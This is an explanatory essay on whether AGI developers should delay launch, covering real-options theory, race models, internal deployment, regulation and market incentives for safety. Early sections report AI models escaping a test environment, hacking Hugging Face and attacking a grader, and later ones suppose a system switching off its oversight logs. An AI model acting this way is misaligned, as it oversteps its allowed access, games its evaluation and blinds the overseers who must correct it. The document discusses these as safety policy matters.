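# Should a Firm Racing to Build AGI Delay Its Launch to Make the System Safer? Rivals, Regulation and the Timing Decision

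## What a firm decides when it decides to launch

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, described it in 2023 as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* quotes this phrase and adds that experts have often accused the company of lowering that standard since. In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, the economists Gries and Naudé (2022) contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, which learns to make predictions within one domain. They also allow that some AGIs would be better and safer than others, so a firm that has built one still has to decide whether it is good enough to sell.

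Alignment is how reliably a system pursues what its developers intend. A very capable system can still be poorly aligned, and its capability makes the poor alignment more dangerous. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was a failure of alignment because the AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about a group of agents with the same misalignment and more capability.

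Developers race when each gains from being ahead of the others. In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm's profit rises with its own system's capability and falls with its rival's, and each firm may reason that if it slows down, the other will press ahead.

In late 2026 the leading firms are close together. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic and OpenAI also have stronger models than the ones they sell. Kaplan (2026) made Anthropic's own capability index public in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. On that index, the company's internal model from November scores 186.3, and Fable 5.2, its best model on sale, scores 179.4 (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*).

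### Launch, keep investing or give up

According to Gries and Naudé, a developer must make the technology work and then make money from it. Profit is far from assured, because a government might nationalise or restrict an AGI, or a competitor might launch another. Until launch, the firm keeps reassessing its position. At any moment it can enter the market with what it has, postpone entry and keep investing in research, or abandon the project. It might abandon the project because the technology has turned out to be a dead end, or because a backlash from consumers and regulators is about to make it unprofitable.

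A profitable launch today can still be the wrong choice if waiting a year would increase its value by enough to cover the cost of another year of research and delayed revenue. During that year, complementary technologies may appear and attitudes may soften, but the rules may equally become stricter, and further research may meet technical obstacles it cannot overcome.

In Gries and Naudé's model, the firm earns nothing from its system until it launches. That assumption fits a drug company with an unapproved medicine better than an AI developer in 2026, which can use an unreleased system for its own research. Some employees would go further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes debates inside both companies about whether to reserve frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them to the public, and whether to train new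 ones at all. A firm that never launches but keeps using its best system has neither entered the market nor given up, and it loses much less from "delay" than Gries and Naudé's model implies.

### Four acts that the word "delay" can cover

**Slowing development** means training the next system later, more slowly or on a smaller scale. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and it left its largest planned training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, by at least six weeks. Lotz gives the main reasons as securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy)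 and improving its alignment.

Amodei calls the general policy pacing, meaning slowing but not halting the development of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A firm that slows down somewhat may still be moving fast. Weeks before the six-week delay became public, an independent monitoring group found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, as reported in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

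**Internal deployment** is a firm's use of its own unreleased system, for example to write code or design experiments. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, distinguish it from development because the system is already performing tasks and generating value, though only inside the organisation that built it. A firm can delay this step too. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models.

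**Release to selected customers** gives only some outsiders access to the system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has fewer restrictions, and only approved cybersecurity and life-sciences organisations can use it, as TechSpot reported.

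**General launch** makes the system available to customers at large. When regulators and safety researchers write "deployment", they usually mean launch, whether general or limited. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) defines deployment decisions as those about releasing a system as a standalone model, an application or a service. It also lists gradual, gated and hosted release as separate strategies, suited to different levels of risk. The form of release matters for timing because some forms are easier to undo. A firm can switch off a service that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

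Postponing a general launch reduces some dangers. Criminals cannot get help from a system they cannot access, and the firm can fix flaws before people come to depend on the product. Other dangers are present from the moment the system runs. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The Hugging Face hack happened during testing, and Mills attributes it to unreleased models, so postponing their launch would not have prevented it.

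Internal systems may run with fewer protections than the ones on sale. Kwon and Casper write that firms often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give them permissions no customer gets, such as reading proprietary code or starting training runs. An employee could misuse such a system, or the system could use this extra access while acting against instructions. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that highly capable internal systems could concentrate power within the companies that own them.

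Internal deployment also affects how fast AI develops. Kwon and Casper call it "upstream" of release, because a firm's use of its best system today shapes which systems exist tomorrow and how soon. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that firms increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. So if a firm withholds a model from customers for six months while its own researchers use it daily, it postpones the revenue, but the model still speeds up development. Slowing development would address that, though it would leave the risk from models that already exist. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on how far capability exceeds safety, and it persists through a pause until safety catches up.

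Delay can even remove a safeguard. Once a product is on the market, users report its faults, outside researchers study it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces none of these signals. This supports outside inspection before launch more than it supports launching early. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their developers, says that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for catching misalignment than assessments of one model at its public release.

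### Reasons to do more research first

Gries and Naudé give three reasons a firm might continue research when it could already sell a product: to improve the system's alignment, to comply with or get around regulation, and to outperform a rival's AGI.

One reason to delay is to work on alignment. If a firm's tests show that its system sometimes switches off the logs that let engineers follow its work, the firm could sell the system with a warning, or it could spend four months finding the training task that rewarded this behaviour and then retrain. Waiting is worthwhile only if the research is likely to succeed, which has been disputed. Amodei thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, since the models of that time could not deceive or act on their own well enough to teach researchers much about those failures. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment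 before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Someone who expects current methods to fail on much stronger systems would put less value on that extra time.

Regulation can delay a launch in two ways. First, a firm may need time to comply. Some rules require developers to state in a report on the model why they are releasing it, and a firm that hasn't finished its tests has little to report. Second, a firm may keep a system off the market so that a rule never applies. Kwon and Casper examine the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in the United States in 2025, whose enforcement provisions apply only when a firm releases a system externally. Under such a law, a company could use its strongest system to run its own research indefinitely without facing enforcement. California's and New York's laws leave less room for this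 because they explicitly cover internal use, though they don't define key terms. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the reach of the European Union's law as an open question.

The most familiar motive from ordinary business is the wish to outperform a rival. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a note telling staff to improve the quality of ChatGPT, even if that delayed other projects such as advertising and a personal assistant. Futurism presents this as a response to steep competition. ChatGPT was already on sale, so the case shows a rival changing what a firm works on, and the delayed products were the less important ones. When a system is still in the laboratory, a rival gives the firm a reason to make it better and a reason to launch it sooner.

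The same work can serve all these purposes. A more reliable system, for example, may satisfy a regulator and win customers. But when a firm can stop depends on its motive. A firm that only wants to beat its rival can stop once its system is the better or safer of the two, even if both are dangerous, and a firm that only wants legal clearance can stop once it has it.

### Whose gain counts

Whether a firm "should" delay depends on the standard applied. Three are common: the firm's own profit, the combined profit of the competing firms, and the welfare of society as a whole. The best choice can differ between them, as the following invented example shows. It ignores interest, and all amounts are in billions of dollars. Firm A has a new system ready, and firm B sells an older, harmless one. If A's system causes a disaster, both firms lose all their profits and everyone else loses 1,000. Each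 year that A waits makes its system safer, but also moves some customers to B and costs the public 5 in delayed benefits.

| A waits | Profit without disaster, A / B | Chance of disaster | A's expected profit | Both firms' expected profit | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50 / 30 | 10% | 45.0 | 72.0 | −28.0 |
| One year | 42 / 38 | 4% | 40.3 | 76.8 | 31.8 |
| Two years | 36 / 42 | 3% | 34.9 | 75.7 | 35.7 |

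The last column is the firms' expected profit minus both the expected harm to everyone else and the benefits lost by waiting. Firm A does best by launching at once. The two firms together do best if A waits a year, because B gains whatever A loses in that year and the lower risk protects both firms' profits. A second year of waiting lowers their combined expected profit, but it is worthwhile for society because it reduces the expected harm to outsiders by another 10.

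Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profit in this sense. A disaster matters to them because it ends their income, and they ignore what it does to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took some of the social loss into account. Amodei says his firm does, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. If so, Anthropic's private standard lies somewhere between the first and last of the table's three right-hand columns, though an outsider cannot easily tell where.

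A longer delay is not always better for society. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean many deaths that AI could have prevented. If the public's loss from delay in the example were 50 a year instead of 5, the best of the three launch dates for society would move from two years to one. A delay that benefits the firms jointly may also not benefit anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Firms that agree to hold back better products may be protecting the public from a disaster, protecting themselves from competition, or both.

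## The value of waiting when no rival is modelled

Even a firm with no rival may gain by postponing a profitable launch, and economists analyse such choices with the theory of real options. A financial call option gives its holder the right, but no obligation, to buy a share later at a fixed price. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, compares a firm's opportunity to invest to such an option. The firm can pay now or later for a project whose future value is uncertain. If it waits, it can invest if the value rises and decline if the value falls. Once it has invested, it no longer has that choice. The option value of waiting is what a firm gains by keeping an irreversible decision open while it learns or improves its product.

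For an AI developer, launch is the irreversible step. The firm can stop selling a system, but it cannot undo the harm already done or fully repair its reputation.

### A launch that can wait a year

Suppose a firm has an AGI ready to sell. A safe launch would earn it 100 (in any unit), and an unsafe one would cost it 300. Its engineers think there is an 80% chance the system is safe, so launching now is worth 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 300 = 20. A year of alignment research would raise that chance to 92%, and launching then would be worth 0.92 × 100 − 0.08 × 300 = 68. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth 68 / 1.1 = 61.8 today. This is 41.8 more than launching now, so the firm should wait, and it should be willing to pay up to that much for the year's research.

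A manager who asks only whether launching today is profitable is comparing it with never launching, not with launching later. On that test the manager would launch today, because 20 is more than zero.

Waiting is clearly better here because an unsafe launch would be so expensive. Each percentage point added to the probability of safety raises the expected value of launching by 4, since the firm becomes more likely to earn 100 and less likely to lose 300. Postponing a gain of 20 by a year costs less than 2. Ignoring the cost of the research, the delay would therefore be justified if it raised the probability of safety from 80% to just over 80.5%.

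The same reasoning shows when to stop. Suppose a second year of research would raise the probability to 95% and a third to 96%.

| Launch | Probability that the system is safe | Value at launch | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 80% | 20 | 20.0 |
| After one year | 92% | 68 | 61.8 |
| After two years | 95% | 80 | 66.1 |
| After three years | 96% | 84 | 63.1 |

The firm does best to launch after two years, when launching is worth 80. Waiting a third year would raise the value to 84, but discounted back to year two that is worth 76.4.

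The firm can also gain from waiting by finding out whether its system is safe. Suppose the year's research can't improve the system but ends with a test that always identifies an unsafe one. The firm launches only if the system passes, which happens 80% of the time, so waiting is worth 80 / 1.1 = 72.7. That is more than the 61.8 from the year of alignment research, and all of the gain comes from being able to cancel the launch. Even if the test misses half of all unsafe systems, waiting is worth 45.5, provided the test never rejects a safe one.

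Waiting is worthwhile only if the firm would act on the test result. If it would launch next year whatever the test showed, waiting would be worth only 20 / 1.1 = 18.2, and it would do better to launch now. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how companies adopt AI, similarly warns, drawing on earlier management research, that a postponed decision counts as a real option only if the firm has a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose and a meaningful choice still to make.

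Pindyck's own example leaves out safety, which makes the role of timing easier to see. A firm can build a factory for $800 that will produce one widget a year for ever. Widgets sell for $100 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now yields a net $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386, so being able to wait is worth $86. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the year's lost revenue would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. Pindyck adds that a firm sometimes can't wait, for instance when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one.

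### When a launch is easier to undo

Irreversibility matters most when the purpose of waiting is to learn. If the firm with the perfect test could also discover in use that its system was unsafe, and withdraw it quickly enough to lose 30 instead of 300, launching now would be worth 80 − 6 = 74, slightly more than the 72.7 from waiting for the test. With these numbers, waiting for the test is better only if an unsafe launch would lose the firm more than about 36.

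Many AI releases are easy to reverse. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) describes a recurring pattern in which developers stay quiet for a long time, issue a burst of small "patches", and occasionally make a "pivot" to a new base model. Patches are cheap and reversible, while pivots cost more and are harder to undo. The paper models both as options that the firm exercises when its private assessment of the product reaches certain levels. The first launch of an AGI would resemble a pivot, so waiting would be more valuable before that launch than before later updates.

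A limited release can combine some of the benefits of waiting and launching. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a company can adopt an AI system fully, wait, or pay a smaller sum for a pilot. With a pilot, the company learns how to use the technology before deciding on the larger commitment, whereas a company that simply waits learns nothing about its own needs. A developer could similarly use a release to selected customers as a pilot, although use by a few dozen trusted organisations may not show what criminals would do with the system.

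### How far profit must exceed cost

In the examples, the firm knows when new information will arrive. A real developer sees its system's prospects change from week to week and needs a rule for when they are good enough to launch. In the standard theory, it launches once the value of launching reaches a threshold higher than the cost of launching.

Dixit, Pindyck and Sodal (1997), in *A Markup Interpretation of Optimal Rules for Irreversible Investment*, compare choosing the threshold to a shop setting a price. A higher price brings more profit on each sale but fewer sales. Similarly, a firm that holds out for a higher value gains more when it invests but probably waits longer, so the gain is worth less today. The number β (beta) measures this loss. If the firm raises its target by 1%, the present value of each dollar of gain falls by about β%.

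Suppose that launching costs 100, the product would be worth 100 if launched now, and β is 2. If the firm waits until the product is worth 150, it will gain 50, but the delay reduces the present value of each unit of gain to (100/150)², or 0.444, so the plan is worth 22.2 today. Waiting until the product is worth 200 gives a gain of 100 at 0.25 per unit, or 25 today. Waiting until it is worth 300 gives 200 × 0.111, which is 22.2 again. In general, the best value at which to launch is β/(β − 1) times the cost, which is 200 in this example.

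The multiple depends heavily on uncertainty. Dixit and colleagues calculate a β of 2.16 for a project with a discount rate of 5%, no expected growth and a volatility of 20% a year, which puts the threshold at 1.86 times the cost. If volatility doubles to 40%, the same formula gives a β of about 1.44 and a threshold of 3.3 times the cost. Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive because the firm can invest after a large rise in value and decline to invest after a large fall. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986), which first derived this rule, found that under reasonable assumptions a firm should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

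### A model of AGI with breakthroughs and backlashes

Gries and Naudé apply this theory to a developer of AGI. In their model, the firm spends a constant amount on research each year until it launches, and interest accrues on past spending. If C is the annual spending and r the interest rate, the total cost after T years is C(e^(rT) − 1)/r. At $10 billion a year and 5% interest, the total is $56.8 billion after five years and $129.7 billion after ten.

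Meanwhile the unlaunched system has a potential profit, which is what it would earn if the firm launched it in its present state. In most real-options models, such a quantity moves continuously. Gries and Naudé make it jump, because investment in AI has historically gone through sudden booms and collapses. Britain's Lighthill Report of 1973, for example, ended one period of investment, and advances in deep learning around 2006 started another. In their model, potential profit stays the same until, at a random moment, a breakthrough raises it by some proportion or a backlash lowers it. If potential profit starts at $10 billion a year, a 40% rise after a breakthrough takes it to $14 billion, and a later 30% fall after a backlash takes it to $9.8 billion.

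The model treats regulation as one kind of backlash. A stricter law lowers potential profit, just as a failed line of research does, and a more favourable law raises it. The firm can't influence the rate at which these shocks arrive, so a developer in this model can't make a ban less likely by building a safer system, or more likely by causing an accident.

After launch, profit follows a second jump process, with its own frequency and jump sizes. It may rise if someone finds a new use for the system, or fall because of a recession or a backlash that begins only once the system is on sale. By then the firm has stopped spending on research and can no longer influence profit. The value of launching is roughly the initial annual profit divided by the difference between the interest rate and the growth rate the firm expects from jumps. With an initial profit of $10 billion and an interest rate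 of 5%, the launched system is worth $200 billion if good and bad jumps cancel out, $250 billion if jumps add 1% a year on average, and about $167 billion if they subtract 1%.

The launch threshold combines these elements:

threshold profit = β/(β − 1) × (interest rate − expected growth from jumps after launch) × accumulated research cost

Suppose the firm has spent $100 billion, including interest, and the middle term is 5%. An annual profit of $5 billion would just cover the cost. If β is 2, the firm waits until potential profit reaches $10 billion a year. The value of β now depends on how often the jumps before launch occur and how large they are.

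Research costs accumulate, so the threshold that potential profit must reach rises every year. Gries and Naudé show that the expected wait is finite only if breakthroughs outweigh backlashes on average. If 60% of jumps are breakthroughs with an average size of 30%, and the rest are backlashes with an average size of 20%, the average jump is +10% and the firm can expect to launch eventually. If the average backlash is 50% instead, the average jump is −2% and the expected wait is no longer finite.

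The threshold formula multiplies money that the firm has already spent, which is hard to defend. Imagine two firms with identical systems and prospects, one of which has spent $50 billion and the other $100 billion. According to the formula, the second should wait for twice as much profit. But neither can recover its past spending by waiting, so both should launch at the same time. In Pindyck's example, the $800 rightly counts because the firm has not yet spent it when it decides. For a developer close to launch, the costs that matter are those of launching and of further research. The rising threshold therefore exaggerates how long a firm with a large research bill should wait.

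### More frequent and larger jumps

Gries and Naudé then ask how changes in the jumps affect the launch date. All four effects are ambiguous in general. They argue that each brings the launch forward if the good jumps sufficiently outweigh the bad ones.

| Change | Effect claimed, if good jumps dominate | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent jumps before launch | Earlier | Research results gain value faster |
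| Larger jumps before launch | Earlier | A single discovery may complete the product |
| More frequent jumps after launch | Earlier | The firm expects new uses and more customers |
| Larger jumps after launch | Earlier | The existing prototype already promises success |

"Larger" here means that breakthroughs become more valuable and backlashes less damaging, both of which improve the firm's prospects. This differs from bigger swings in both directions, which would favour waiting in the standard theory.

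All four results require the average jump before launch to be upward. The two results about the period before launch also require β to fall as jumps become more frequent or larger, and the two about the period after launch require the gains from upward jumps to outweigh the losses from downward ones. A further condition, a technical inequality, turns out to be a mistake.

The trouble is clearest in Proposition 6, which covers more frequent jumps after launch. According to its text, they may bring launch forward, but the derivative below it is positive, which would mean a later launch. The appendix links the positive sign to an assumption that negative jumps outnumber positive ones, so the text and the formula describe opposite cases.

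A sign error affects all four results. In Gries and Naudé's formula for the expected wait, a higher threshold always takes longer to reach, but their derivative of the formula has a minus sign where it should have a plus. As a result, their technical inequality in effect requires that a higher threshold make the firm launch sooner. With the sign corrected, the inequality is unnecessary and Proposition 6 makes sense. If good jumps dominate after launch, launching is worth more, so the threshold falls and the firm enters earlier. If backlashes dominate, more frequent jumps delay entry, which fits the case in the appendix. The result for larger jumps after launch also still holds.

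The results for jumps before launch are harder to derive, because more frequent breakthroughs speed up progress but also make it more valuable to wait for the next one, which raises the threshold for launching. Suppose potential profit has to rise by 10 and is rising by 2 a year, so the wait is five years. If more frequent breakthroughs increase the speed to 3 a year but the required rise to 18, the wait becomes six years. Larger breakthroughs have the same two opposing effects. A developer whose research is going unusually well may therefore have reason to launch later.

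The corrected results mean that a firm expecting harsher regulation after launch should demand a higher profit before launching. Gries and Naudé suggest that governments could use this effect by threatening a developer's future profits until its AGI reaches a satisfactory quality. In their model, the threat would delay launch but give the firm no reason to spend the extra time on safety, because shocks hit safe and unsafe systems alike. To give it a reason, the threat would have to depend on how safe the system was.

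### Safety that counts only through profit

Gries and Naudé do not measure safety separately, so a safer system matters to the firm in their model only if it would earn more. They conclude that when prospects after launch improve, the firm may prefer to enter early with a prototype that is "not perfect, and perhaps subject to safety risks". Strong demand can therefore shorten the period of safety research even though the danger hasn't changed.

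The opening example gave the firm a strong motive for caution by making it bear a loss of 300. Suppose instead that an unsafe system would sell just as well as a safe one and that all the harm would fall on other people. The firm would then launch at once, because launching now would earn 100 for certain and launching in a year would be worth only 90.9. The research would still reduce the chance of harm from 20% to 8%, but the firm would gain nothing from it. The firm therefore has a reason to wait, and so to protect other people, only if it bears enough of the loss itself, whether through liability or through damage that reaches every developer.

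The 92% also needs justifying, because nobody has measured how productive safety research is, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In a scenario Gan builds from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a laboratory that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the hazard (the rate at which a disaster occurs) every 2.9 months. At that speed, reducing the chance of an unsafe launch from 20% to 8%, or about 1.3 halvings, would take roughly four months. If research were a quarter as productive, a full year would raise the probability of safety only to about 90%.

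Waiting would still be worth 55.4, against 20 for launching now. But the most the firm should pay for the research would fall from 41.8 to 35.4, so a programme that cost 38 would no longer be worthwhile. Safety research could be expensive because it needs the same chips as serving customers and training stronger models. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory at full speed gives safety research only 5% of its computing power.

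The most serious omission in Gries and Naudé's model is a rival that makes its own decisions. A competing AGI can arrive, but it does not react to what the firm does. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that their study covers only a single actor's timing, and that the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting. A rival that might launch during the year would lower the 61.8 in the example, possibly to less than 20.

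### Who can afford to wait

Gries and Naudé concluded in 2022 that AGI would take too much time and money for most private entrepreneurs. They wrote that if anyone invented it, it would probably be a government or a very large company such as Google or Alibaba. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri reached much the same conclusion in *Investing in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

They were right about the expense. Google is indeed one of the leading developers, but two others, OpenAI and Anthropic, are private companies that were far from corporate giants in 2022. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. In November it received about $11 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). 凤凰网's *刚刚，OpenAI被曝又拿730亿，估值超8.3万亿* (2026) reported that potential investors in Anthropic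 were then discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion for its planned stock market listing.

The model could not have predicted this, because it doesn't limit what a firm can borrow or raise, and Gries and Naudé put no figures on the cost of AGI or the profit from it. The model also leaves out the income that real developers earn by selling each generation of AI models while they work on the next. This income helps them persuade investors to pay for more research.

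But investors' patience is limited. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI first hoped to raise at least $30 billion in its autumn round, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then cut the target to at most $20 billion after AI shares fell sharply. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall as Investors Refuse to Keep Cutting* (Tangermann, 2026) described the company's fundraising as falling short. Blackstone, an investment firm, told investors that Anthropic's debt might receive a "junk" credit rating after the listing.

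A higher required return makes waiting less attractive even without a rival. If investors required 25% instead of 10%, launching after one year in the earlier table would be worth 54.4 today, compared with 51.2 for launching after two years, so the firm would give up the second year of safety research.

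## Being safer than the rival as a reason to delay

A firm with a competitor may delay its launch to make its system safer than the rival's. This would improve its relative safety, which is how safe its system is compared with the rival's, whereas absolute safety is how unlikely the system is to cause harm. Suppose firm A's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and firm B's has a 20% chance. A's system is safer, but its risk is still far higher than anyone would accept from an aircraft. If B then cuts its risk to 5%, A's system becomes the less safe of the two, even though its own risk has not changed.

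Customers act on how safe they believe each system is. They may prefer B because its chatbot refuses more alarming requests, while A has spent its money on protecting its model's weights from theft, which customers don't see. A firm that delays to win customers will work on the safety measures they notice, which may have little to do with the worst dangers.

Delaying to be safer than a rival makes commercial sense only if safety helps a firm win. Economic models start from opposite assumptions about whether it does.

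### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) treats safety as something that slows a team down. *AI and Society* published the article version in 2016, and *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) describes it as one of the first models of an AI race.

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds. For example, a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.6 and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster.

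The teams do take this danger into account. Each values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any rival's. If one of n teams cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally safe rival win. But in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster rises by 0.01. The gain and loss balance when s = µ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ at 1.5 and full enmity, two teams would each choose a safety of 0.75, and five teams would each choose 0.3.

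Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know more. For µ = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

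Less enmity always reduces the risk, because teams then mind losing less. Adding teams usually increases it, since a team that will probably lose anyway has little to gain from being careful. But adding teams can reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. For example, with µ (the importance of skill relative to risk-taking) at 4 and e (enmity) at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

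The number of teams may stay small in any case. In Naudé and Dimitri's model, teams must invest in research to compete for a prize that only one can win, so only the most competitive take part.

The result about knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak also learns that it can win only by taking risks. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader takes as many precautions as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to gamble. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 in capability chooses a safety level of only 0.3. The runner-up could match the leader's score only by dropping every precaution, so the leader is the safer of the two, but its AI still has a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

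In such a race, no team gains by being safer than its rival. The further ahead a firm is, the longer it can delay for safety without being overtaken. The leading American developers are barely ahead, so they can delay very little.

The model leaves out customers, who might refuse to buy a reckless team's product. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds this possibility. Teams that ignore safety move faster and win a larger share of the market, but with some probability the public finds out and they earn nothing. If a team with one careful rival could double its speed by dropping precautions, its share would rise from a half to two thirds. A 25% chance of exposure would bring its expected share back down to a half, so the team does better to be careful if the chance is any higher.

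### Safety as a quality that sells

If customers prefer the safer system, relative safety can justify a delay. Imagine a market worth 100 a year for five years. Firm A could launch now, with a system about as safe as its rival's, and take half the market, earning 250. Or it could spend six months making its system visibly safer and then take 60% of the market for the remaining four and a half years, earning 270. (Both sums ignore interest and the cost of research.)

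The delay is worthwhile only if A remains the safer firm for more than two and a half years. If the rival catches up on safety a year after A's launch, A earns 60 in that year and 175 afterwards, for a total of 235, which is less than it would have earned by launching at once. The arithmetic is the same whether the two systems have a 1% and a 2% chance of disaster or a 20% and a 40% chance.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which unsafe AI costs its users money. One provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If an agency's chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. More safety training makes such accidents rarer. The provider can do this training for all the firms, and each firm can add its own.

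Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, and it ignores their loss. Suppose two agencies offer fairly similar services (0.8 on Tsoy's scale, where 1 would mean identical) and accident costs halve whenever safety training doubles. Tsoy's formulas imply that, for a given effort by the provider, the chatbots get 29% more safety training than would maximise the industry's profit. With five agencies the excess is 91%. But each of the five gives its chatbot about 20% less safety training than each agency does when there are only two, because it sells less and so gains less from cutting its costs.

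The provider tends to spend too little on safety because it does the work first and negotiates fees afterwards, when its customers can keep part of the benefit. If an improvement would save the agencies 10 and the provider can recover only half of that in fees, it won't spend 6 to make it. The agencies would together pay the difference, but each bargains alone. The provider invests more under a flat subscription than under a charge for each unit of text, because charging for use discourages the agencies from using the model.

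Regulation can raise safety spending in this market. A minimum standard for the agencies' chatbots or the provider's model never reduces total safety training, though a very strict one could make the agencies give up AI or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy contrasts this result with earlier work by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak rules for a single customer firm could backfire. Fines for accidents also increase safety spending but reduce profit, while subsidies increase it using public money.

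These results apply only partly to a race to AGI. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the main model has just one provider, so it cannot show whether OpenAI would delay a launch to be safer than Anthropic. Tsoy does show that rivalry pushes firms towards safety when they bear the cost of accidents. "Too much" safety also has a narrow meaning here, because Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

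### Too much safety research or too little

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two assumptions. A race to be first drives up research spending, but firms put the money where it wins the most business. They may therefore do too much or too little safety research, depending on how much business it wins. Suppose that $10 million spent on reliability would win a firm 3% of the market, while the same sum spent on new abilities would win it 2%. A fiercer race would lead the firm to spend more on reliability. But if $10 million spent on preventing a rare catastrophe would win no customers, a fiercer race would draw money away from that work.

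Trout's example of profitable safety research is work on "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucinations discourage banks and other cautious customers, so a firm that eliminated the problem would gain a large advantage. When products are close substitutes, firms may spend more on such improvements than is efficient, in order to take customers from each other.

Catastrophes are different because they are rare and uncertain, and many of the victims would not be customers. Research to prevent them is also expensive at the start and easy for rivals to copy. Trout adds that a start-up losing money quickly has more reason to fear falling behind this year than a lawsuit over a disaster that may never happen. Trout sees signs of neglect in reports of firms rushing tests for dangerous capabilities and in a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety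 research to have higher priority. Trout works for a company that insures AI, which has an interest in the conclusion that insurance could help but did not pay for the research.

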